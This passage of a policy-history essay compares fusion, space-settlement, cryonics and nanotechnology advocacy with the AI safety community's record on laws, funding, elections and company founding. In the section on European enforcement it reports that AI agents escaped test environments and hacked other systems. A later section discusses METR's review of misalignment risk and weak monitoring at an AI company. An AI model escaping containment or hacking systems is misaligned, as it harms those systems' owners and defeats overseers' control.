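The deepest cuts came in the 1990s. By Dean's figures, Congress reduced the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, puts the 1996 cut at 40%, but Dean's figures give 33% for that year and 38% over the two. Congress told the department to focus on the underlying science, and the programme dropped its target date for a power plant. Rowberg found that committees still expressed support for fusion's goals throughout the programme's public history,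 but these statements did not commit Congress to any spending.

### Robert Conn's explanation for fusion's budgets

Robert Conn, a fusion engineer who chaired the advisory committee that helped to reorganise the programme in 1996, thought that fusion scientists had misunderstood their own history. He argued in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) that scientific results had never been enough to cause a large and lasting increase in funding. He wrote that every major rise or fall in US funding since 1970 had followed an event outside the field.

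| Outside event | What followed, by Conn's account |
|---|---|
| Oil crisis of 1973 | Magnetic fusion grew from about $30 million a year to more than $300 million by 1980 |
| Reagan's election and the fall in oil prices | The government largely ignored the 1980 Act, and the years of growth ended |
| Reagan's 1985 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev | The two countries agreed to co-operate on fusion, which led to the ITER project |
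| End of underground nuclear tests in 1992 | Weapons laboratories backed a giant laser, and laser fusion grew from about $200 million a year to more than $500 million |
| Republican victory in Congress in 1994 | Magnetic fusion lost a third of its budget in two years |

The laser is Conn's best example. Scientists had been asking for one since the mid-1980s, and many weapons designers had opposed it because they preferred to spend the money on tests. When the tests stopped, the case for the laser as an energy experiment had hardly changed, but the designers needed another way to check that old weapons would work, so they changed sides.

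The weakness of Conn's method is that something important happens in most years, so anyone can find an event to explain a budget change. A fairer test would also count events that changed nothing, such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which Conn himself says did not weaken American support for fusion. Scientific results also mattered more than his summary suggests. The mirror experiment was easy to cancel because smaller mirror machines had disappointed while tokamaks were doing well. Outside events seem to have determined the total funding for fusion, and results helped determine which projects received it.

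A later event is a better test of Conn's view, and supports it. The laser that the weapons laboratories had backed became the National Ignition Facility, whose energy gain in December 2022 was the most celebrated result in the field's history. The Energy Department's main fusion research budget then rose 3.5%, roughly the rate of inflation, from $763 million in 2023 to $790 million in 2024.

He concluded that fusion scientists should keep a balanced programme and have plans ready, because nobody could predict the next opportunity. In 1973 they could meet a sudden demand for energy research because some of them had already begun designing reactors.

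### The AI safety community's record

The AI safety community has had more success with legislation than any of the older movements except fusion. Like L5, it has usually had larger allies.

#### Stopping federal pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have pre-empted most state AI laws by stopping states from enforcing them for ten years. In July the Senate removed this provision by 99 votes to 1. Safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, had lobbied against it. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, children's charities and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices had also lobbied against it. It is hard to credit a vote of 99 to 1 to any one of these opponents, and most of those outside the safety groups had little interest in the loss of control over AI.

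Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left pre-emption out of the annual defence bill. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

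A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 made the choice harder for safety groups. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

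A coalition that can stop a bill may therefore be unable to pass one. Audits of the largest AI companies matter a great deal to people who worry about loss of control, but a union or a privacy group may gain little from them. Similarly, L5's allies in the mining industry had no reason to help it fund solar power satellites.

The community has not stopped AI development itself. No government has adopted the general pause that campaigners asked for in 2023, and on this issue the large companies mostly oppose the community.

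#### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI according to its use, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit easily into this scheme because they have many uses. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, was among the groups that asked for the law to cover them. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added stronger duties for the developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace those duties with voluntary codes late in 2023, partly to protect their own AI companies.

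The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Authors and publishers had also wanted rules for general-purpose models, hoping to learn what the companies had trained them on. Smaller European companies wanted the big developers to share responsibility for products built on their models. The institute's early lobbying probably helped put the subject on the agenda, but only ChatGPT made it urgent. This fits Conn's lesson, since the law was still in draft and advocates had proposals ready when the outside event came.

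In California, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill in 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them for serious failures. OpenAI, Meta and several prominent Democrats opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then appointed an expert panel, which recommended making companies disclose more. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, which safety groups got by giving up most of what the companies had fought hardest against. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Encode and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored the new bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

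New York followed in December 2025. Its legislature had passed a stronger bill with support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it closer to California's. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, whereas California usually allows 15 days. By then some developers had their own reason to accept the law, because two similar state laws are easier to obey than two different ones.

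These state laws are the clearest case of the AI safety community's influence, because its organisations helped write and promote them from the start. But the laws are much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed.

#### Money and enforcement

Most AI safety laws cost governments little because companies do the testing and reporting. But someone has to read the reports and investigate, so a regulator without staff is much like a fusion programme without a budget. California's law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but that part takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

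The federal government has provided little money for testing AI. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American AI safety institute in fiscal year 2024, about 2% of what fusion got in 1983 even before adjusting for inflation. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits asked Congress to make the institute permanent. Congress didn't, and the next administration changed the institute's name and remit. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the June 2026 draft would put existing AI programmes into law. Even if the draft passed, the programmes would need an appropriation every year.

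Britain gave more, starting with £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. Safety researchers had argued for such a body, but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also wanted a field in which Britain could lead the world.

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those incidents, rather than a campaign, gave the Commission a reason to use its powers.

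#### Spending on the 2026 elections

The space movement barely tried to buy political influence. *Organizing for Politics* (Michaud, 1986) describes a political action committee, Campaign for Space, that gave about $4,000 to 28 candidates in the 1984 elections, or roughly $140 each. Political action committees of all kinds gave $113 million in that election cycle.

AI has attracted far more money on both sides. In August 2025 supporters of lighter regulation launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI law who was running for Congress. Two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic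 gave it $20 million in February 2026. The safety side could therefore compete, but it relied heavily on money from a company that builds AI.

It would be hard to show that either side changed the outcome. The Democrats did well nationally in November 2026, and a swing like that helps candidates win whatever their views on AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The threat of campaign spending may have mattered more than its effect on votes. A legislator who sees a group spend heavily against someone who wrote an AI law may decide not to write one, and election results will not show that effect.

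#### Talks between the United States and China

Since 2023 safety organisations have brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, to agree on dangers that both countries should avoid. The two governments have since begun their own talks. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. President Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included this.

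The scientists' meetings may have given officials ideas and a shared vocabulary, but both governments had strong reasons of their own to talk, such as avoiding a military accident and keeping powerful AI away from criminals. Nothing published so far shows that the talks would have gone differently without the safety groups.

The 1985 summit suggests that scientists can influence such meetings. Conn credits much of the agreement on fusion to Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet plasma physicist who advised Gorbachev and had spent years working with Western colleagues on a joint reactor design. But the agreement did not secure lasting American support. The ITER project began two years after the summit, but in 1998 Congress ordered the United States to withdraw, and the country did not rejoin until 2003.

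## When companies take over the goal

Governments funded fusion unreliably and space colonies hardly at all. Since about 2000, private companies have taken over much of the practical work on both. Their founders are typically rich admirers of the idea or researchers whose grants have ended. Because the goal may be decades away, the companies need something to sell in the meantime, and what they can sell largely determines which part of the goal gets built. The advocates who kept the idea alive have little say in this unless a company hires them.

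### Commercial spaceflight

Gerard O'Neill went into business in the 1980s with Geostar, a satellite-positioning company that went bankrupt the year before he died. His admirers did better, most clearly Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. According to The Space Review, Bezos spoke in favour of space colonies at his high-school graduation in 1982. He then studied at Princeton, where O'Neill taught, and led the campus chapter of a student space society. He founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. At an event in Washington in 2019, he showed pictures of O'Neill's cylindrical space colonies, credited O'Neill and repeated his argument that a growing civilisation would run short of energy on Earth.

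This is good evidence that O'Neill shaped what Bezos hopes for, but weaker evidence that Blue Origin would not exist without O'Neill. Bezos also traces his interest in space to watching the first Moon landing at age five, and Amazon made him rich enough to act on it.

In 2001 Elon Musk gave money to the Mars Society, the engineer Robert Zubrin's advocacy group, and planned to land a small greenhouse on Mars. He found rockets too expensive to buy and started SpaceX in 2002 to build cheaper ones. So advocates did influence SpaceX, but they wanted to live on a planet, which O'Neill had argued against.

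In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX had shifted its attention to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. SpaceX also wants to build satellites on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver, the electromagnetic launcher in O'Neill's plans. The similarity suggests O'Neill's influence but may be a coincidence, since Arthur C. Clarke had already published the idea in 1950 and anyone who wants to move heavy loads off an airless world with weak gravity is likely to think of it.

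The historian Patrick McCray makes the broader claim that private space companies owe something to O'Neill's belief that space should be a place rather than a government programme. That is hard to test, because Americans had many other reasons to favour private enterprise in the 1980s. It is easier to trace the career of Lori Garver, who ran the National Space Society for nine years. As NASA's deputy administrator from 2009, she fought strong opposition in Congress and at NASA to have companies carry astronauts for a fixed price. SpaceX flew its first NASA crew in 2020. NASA had been paying companies to develop cargo ships on similar terms since 2006, so Garver extended an existing policy, but the extension might well have failed without her.

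O'Neill's plans depended on cheap, frequent launches, which now exist. His 1978 scheme assumed 60 Shuttle flights a year, which at 29 tons each would have lifted 1,740 tons to low orbit. SpaceX made more than 160 launches in 2025. Its Falcon 9 rocket can lift about 17 tons when its booster is recovered, so the launches had a combined capacity of roughly 2,700 tons. Most of them carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Starlink's customers pay for those launches, but no comparable group is willing to pay for a colony.

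Blue Origin still says its aim is for millions of people to live and work in space for the benefit of Earth. Its large rocket, New Glenn, first reached orbit in January 2025 and landed its booster that November. The company has made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, a small step towards O'Neill's idea of building with material from the Moon. Since 2023, SpaceX has been test-flying Starship, the giant rocket it intends for settlers. Neither company has built anywhere for people to live permanently in space.

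Meanwhile, the advocates have kept designing colonies. In 2013 the National Space Society's magazine ran a cover story on Kalpana One, a cylinder 500 metres across for 3,000 people. According to The Space Review, the article had almost nothing on how to build it or what it would cost. That summer the society also put out a statement saying that it did not want the future shown in the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live in a space colony above a ruined Earth. The suspicion that space colonies would be for the rich is harder to answer now that two of the world's richest men are the main backers of space settlement.

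### Private fusion

Fusion's advocates had mostly been its scientists, so when companies took over, many of them simply changed employer. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) recounts how physicists at MIT pushed their tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, further than anyone had pushed one before on 30 September 2016. The machine shut down that day because the Energy Department had stopped paying for it. The work led to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of MIT in 2018. Helion Energy has a similar origin, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The physicist John Slough kept working on an unfashionable reactor design with small contracts from NASA and the US Air Force until an employee, David Kirtley, saw that it could become a company.

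Four companies raised just over half of the fusion industry's money in the record year that ended in July 2026. Commonwealth, Proxima Fusion, Helion and Inertia Enterprises together raised about $2.3 billion, going by the figures in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Estimates of the all-time total differ. The Fusion Industry Association put it at $14.2 billion in July 2026, but American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) describes a report that already put it at about $15.2 billion in September 2025. That report covered 77 companies and the association surveyed 56, which may explain the difference.

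General Fusion, a Canadian company, became the first company devoted to fusion to list on a stock exchange when it joined Nasdaq on 13 July 2026 by merging with a shell company that was already listed. It had about $150 million in cash, but Nichols (2026), in *General Fusion begins trading on Nasdaq*, notes that it had laid off staff and publicly appealed for money only a year earlier, so its listing is doubtful evidence of success. TAE Technologies' merger with Trump Media, the company that runs the social network Truth Social, still needed a shareholder vote on 14 December, according to a November filing by Trump Media (2026), although World Nuclear News already counts TAE as listed.

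Commonwealth has raised more than any other fusion company. A $1 billion round in August brought its total to $4 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The new money will go towards ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant that the company hopes to have running in Virginia in the early 2030s, though Fusion Energy Base reports that the round will not cover the plant's full cost. The company first has to show that SPARC, its demonstration tokamak in Massachusetts, works. SPARC is about 80% built and should be finished in early to mid-2027. In 2021 the company expected it to reach net energy in 2025.

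#### What "net energy" leaves out

When fusion companies say "net energy", they usually mean that *Q*, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma, is above 1. A power station needs a much higher *Q*. If it could recover a fraction *r* of its heating electricity without any fusion taking place, it would need a *Q* of 1/*r* − 1 to break even. For a station that boils water to drive a turbine, *r* might be 0.2, so *Q* would have to reach 4, and it would have to be higher still to power the magnets and pumps.

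Shankland (2026) argues in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC has a wide margin for reaching a *Q* of 1, because Commonwealth designed it to exceed 10. Shankland works for the company, but the argument is reasonable. Outside physicists had worried most about the magnets, and the company has now tested 13 of the main ones and found them nearly identical. But SPARC will not generate electricity, whatever *Q* it reaches.

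In a note for the Belfer Center, John Holdren shows how large the remaining gap can be. In 2023 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in Britain, produced a third as much fusion power as it received in heating. Holdren calculates that it would have needed about 70 times more electricity from fusion to cover what it drew from its supply. This is a harsh standard for newer designs such as SPARC, whose superconducting magnets use much less power than the British machine's copper ones.

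#### The argument over schedules

Many physicists expect the experiments to work but think the companies are too optimistic about what comes afterwards. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) quotes two of them. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce surplus electricity by the late 2030s, but expects about ten years of testing after that and a commercial reactor around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international ITER project, thinks the experimental machines of the next decade will run for perhaps 20 seconds at a time, too short to supply a grid. But 71% of the companies in the association's survey expected a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*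 (2026). Like the companies, Cowley and Bécoulet also have an interest here, since they work for public projects that compete with the companies for staff and attention.

Helion has made the boldest promise. In 2023 it agreed to open a plant by 2028 and supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2029, and it will pay penalties if it fails. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other and squeezes them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it should drive a current through the surrounding coils, with no need for a steam turbine. Helion says it can recover more than 95% of the energy this way. If *r* were 0.95, the break-even *Q* would be only about 0.05.

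Slough, who has split with Helion, thinks that plasmas thrown together so fast will become unstable and fall apart before enough fusion can happen. Kirtley, now Helion's chief executive, says Slough relies on "dated" models and that many instabilities do not have time to grow during such a short pulse. Karl Lackner and colleagues at a German plasma institute object that Helion's calculations assume the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons, although collisions between them even out their temperatures. Helion again replies that its pulses are quick enough. Measurements could settle both disputes, but the company publishes very little data on how its plasma performs.

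Outsiders can at least check Helion's dates. The company once projected net electricity from an earlier machine by 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson told S&P Global that its current prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate electricity that year (*Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025), but by mid-2026 the company had published no results confirming net power. Kirtley told Fortune (2026) in February that the 2028 plant was on schedule, though "an aggressive milestone". *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that by September the company was hedging.

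The Energy Department has a better way to test such promises. In its milestone programme, it agrees on targets with a company in advance and pays a fixed sum only after the company meets one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* says that 14 independent experts reviewed ARC's early design as part of the programme. Commonwealth wants Congress to expand the programme to help pay for the first power plants. It notes that NASA spent $788 million on the cargo programme that served as the model for this one, and credits that spending with helping SpaceX become dominant. SpaceX recently sold shares at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. But NASA was paying companies to do more cheaply what governments had done for decades, whereas no government has ever run a fusion power plant.

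### Preservation start-ups

Investors have put much less into preserving people, and most of that money has gone to a company with a nearer goal. Laura Deming and Hunter Davis started Until Labs, originally called Cradle, in California. They hope to eventually pause and restart a whole patient's life, but plan to begin by storing organs for transplant, which hospitals already need. The company had raised more than $100 million by late 2025. In 2024 it reported electrical activity in a slice of rat brain that its scientists had vitrified and rewarmed. However, a thin slice cools and warms evenly, so it avoids the problems that make large organs difficult to preserve.

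Nectome, another American start-up, wants to preserve the information in a brain. It uses aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described to neuroscientists in their survey. In 2018 the method won a prize for a pig's brain in which the connections between cells were still visible under an electron microscope. But the fixative kills the cells, so a future technician would probably have to copy the brain's contents into something else. MIT cut ties with Nectome that year, after press reports that the company hoped to preserve terminally ill people while they were still alive, under assisted-dying laws.

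The Berlin company Tomorrow Bio sells cryonics in its traditional form, with teams that go to the deathbed. By early 2025 it had preserved only a handful of people but had signed up almost 700. This shows that younger companies can find customers, which the older organisations had always struggled to do, but it is not evidence that revival is possible.

### Safety advocates who founded AI companies

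If SpaceX builds a city on the Moon, people who campaigned for space settlement will have what they wanted. An AI safety advocate who founds a successful AI company, by contrast, ends up building what they feared. People with such fears helped found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now build the world's most advanced AI systems.

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told readers of LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Around that event they met Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

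Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Altman had written that February that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Musk had just given $10 million for safety research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged OpenAI $30 million, and its director joined OpenAI's board. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but his remark about DeepMind's funding fits the other evidence.

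In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Tallinn later said he was glad to have a safety-focused company but that founding another AI company was also a form of proliferation.

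#### Did it help?

The founders usually defend themselves by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders, where they can study the strongest models and set standards that rivals feel pressure to match. There is some evidence that they do influence rivals, and more than any L5 member ever influenced a rocket company. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. Laws in California and Europe now require large developers to have plans of this kind.

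Critics say the founders made their own assumption come true. They brought money and talent to human-level AI when few others took it seriously, and each new company gave the others a reason to hurry. Even safety research contributed. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them from the safety community, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made models better at doing what users wanted and helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Anthropic had a chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic entered the market within months.

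Powerful AI would probably have come without any of these founders. Google researchers with no particular connection to the safety community invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and video gamers had already paid for the development of fast chips. But it might have come some years later, and critics think those years would have been valuable. The defence that AI would have come anyway is strongest for Anthropic, because OpenAI and DeepMind were already racing by 2021, and weakest for DeepMind, which started when hardly anyone was racing.

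Critics also argue that the companies have made the community dependent on them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Safety researchers inside a company also rely on it for their salaries and access to its models, and their shares are worth more if it does well.

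Formal control has not always helped either. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which included two members with links to the safety community, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without its employees. Nearly all of them threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

#### METR's review of Anthropic

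Independent testers could make up for some of this dependence. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, itself came out of the safety community, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions.

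METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If METR is correct, the reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable, even if their behaviour stays the same.

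The review is a good sign in one respect. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A tester that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published that. Still, METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and unpublished material, and a company that disliked a review could share less the next time. METR also can't make a company act on its findings, whereas the Energy Department can refuse to pay Commonwealth if the experts reject its design.

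## Warning about a technology that has not arrived

METR could question Anthropic's reassurances because it had working models to examine, whereas people who warned about molecular manufacturing never had a working machine. Eric Drexler wanted assemblers to be built, but he also warned that they might destroy most life on Earth, which makes his movement the closest of the older four to AI safety. Advocates of space settlement, cryonics and fusion had no comparable catastrophe to warn about.

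### Machines that copy themselves

An assembler that could make almost anything could also make another assembler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the number of machines would double each round, reaching about 69 billion after 36 rounds, or ten hours. In a passage reprinted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he described artificial bacteria that could "spread like blowing pollen, replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust". This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

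Copying on this scale would need large amounts of material and energy. In 2000 Robert Freitas calculated that replicators feeding on living things would also give off a lot of heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months to finish. Faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. People might therefore have time to respond, though Freitas had to guess at the properties of machines nobody had designed.

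Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the warning to a much larger audience in an essay for Wired in April 2000. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He also feared that small groups could misuse them without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. The environmental writer Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

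### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler's supporters preferred safety rules to giving up the technology, and had begun writing them before Joy's essay appeared. Twelve people, including Drexler and Christine Peterson, met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft the rules. The Foresight Institute published the first public version in June 2000 with a press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

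The main rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The Foresight Institute suggested several ways to ensure this. Designers could make a machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or set a date on which it would stop working. They could broadcast its instructions from outside, so that a stray machine would have no blueprint. If a machine had to carry its own, they could encrypt the blueprint so that a copying error would scramble the whole design instead of producing a mutant.

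The guidelines relied mainly on developers to regulate themselves, with cheaper insurance for those who complied. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring insurance. The group did not endorse a treaty. It argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it, and that only countries that obeyed it would fall behind.

The group modeled its guidelines on the US government's rules for recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), which even privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. Biologists were already combining DNA when they debated those rules in the 1970s, so they could try out the precautions and relax them as they learned more. The group could not do this, because nobody had a replicator in 2000. A later version of the group's guidelines consisted of self-assessment scorecards, according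 to the Foresight Institute, but the most dangerous machines they covered did not exist.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study the dangers further. Freitas and Merkle report that the centre thought grey goo would have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry and read its own blueprint, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build copies from them, all in one tiny package. The centre considered this a difficult engineering project and worried more about what people would do with a working molecular factory, such as making cheap weapons or wrecking existing industries. The centre drew on a small circle of people. When it released eleven essays on long-term nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute remarked that its own followers would know most of the writers from its conferences.

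### The alarm of 2003 and the turn to nanoparticles

In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in late 2002, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. That April, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, under headlines about "grey goo". He later wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet.

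In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The academies reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they discussed grey goo only in an annex. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, which companies were already making. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces can behave differently as very small particles, which people may inhale or absorb. The academies advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes as hazardous, and wanted a safety review before companies used free nanoparticles in consumer products.

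Toxicologists could test this risk on animals. By 2004 they had found damage in the lungs of rodents dosed with carbon nanotubes, and in 2008 a British team found that long nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos. Regulators could extend existing laws on chemicals and workplace safety.

The Foresight Institute soon changed its emphasis too. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) discussed the toxicity of nanoparticles before turning to molecular machines, and said that manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. David Forrest, who later argued for the field inside the Energy Department, presented this version at a meeting held by the US Senate's environment committee, according to the Foresight Institute.

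### Drexler narrows the claim

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing could grow quickly without free-living replicators. A factory would contain many small, specialised tools, each fixed in place and supplied with power, materials and instructions from outside. Together the tools could build a second factory, so capacity could still double repeatedly, but none could work on its own. Jacobstein compared a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

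Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". Physics did not forbid a runaway replicator, he wrote, but nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building one. He had raised the danger in 1986 because he feared that readers would be dazzled by the benefits. He still thought he had been right to raise it, but wished he had chosen a less catchy name and described a machine like a desktop printer. He thought the main danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology.

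Drexler had a reason to calm people, since he believed the fear had held back research. But his 1992 book *Nanosystems* had already described factories with fixed machinery, so he did not invent the argument for that purpose. The argument is convincing about accidents but weaker about sabotage. Jacobstein, who accepted it, still thought a determined group of terrorists could build a free-living replicator, though with considerable difficulty.

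### Was the warning wrong?

The simplest reason the warning faded is that nobody built the machines, so a reader worried by Joy's essay had no new cause for alarm five years later. Nanoparticles also gave officials and toxicologists something more immediate to study. Drexler's change of emphasis probably mattered less, because the British academies had already been at work for about a year when his paper with Phoenix came out. But it meant the scenario lost its best-known source.

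None of this shows that Drexler's warning was wrong, because he described what might happen if people built free-living replicators, and nobody has. To refute it, someone would have to prove that such machines can't work or that nobody could make them dangerous. Richard Smalley's chemical objections, if correct, would come close to proving that they can't work. Phoenix and Drexler showed only that manufacturers would not need such replicators.

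Calling the warning premature assumes that the machines will arrive eventually and that people in 1986 knew too little to prepare for them. The second assumption has some support, because early safety rules can easily be written for the wrong design. The 2000 guidelines dealt largely with replicators, although Drexler says that designers had begun abandoning small replicators more than a decade before 2004.

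The warning was useful only if it changed something for the better. It did not clearly make the designs safer, because Drexler says he prefers factories for their simplicity and efficiency. The British report is the best candidate for a benefit. Fear of grey goo helped to make nanotechnology a public issue, and the inquiry that followed gave sensible advice about nanoparticles. But the ETC Group was already campaigning about nanoparticles, so an inquiry might have happened anyway. The warning about replicators seems premature, and it may turn out to be wrong. Drexler's broader concern about deliberate misuse is still untested.

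### Did AI developers ignore nanotechnology's lessons?

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley drew a more favourable lesson from this history in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised in The Conversation. They wrote that nanotechnology had faced protests and even a bombing campaign against researchers. In their account, the field avoided a wider backlash by involving outsiders, including activists, teachers and social scientists, in decisions about risk. They thought AI developers were ignoring this lesson, because the White House was mostly consulting company bosses and the Senate preferred technical experts.

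Maynard helped to lead the American work on nanotechnology's risks, so he was partly judging his own efforts. It is also hard to show that public engagement prevented a backlash. In a 2008 poll for the project where he was chief science adviser, about half of American adults said they had heard nothing about nanotechnology, and people rarely protest against something they have not heard of. Most of the products were unremarkable, such as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, and none caused a well-known disaster.

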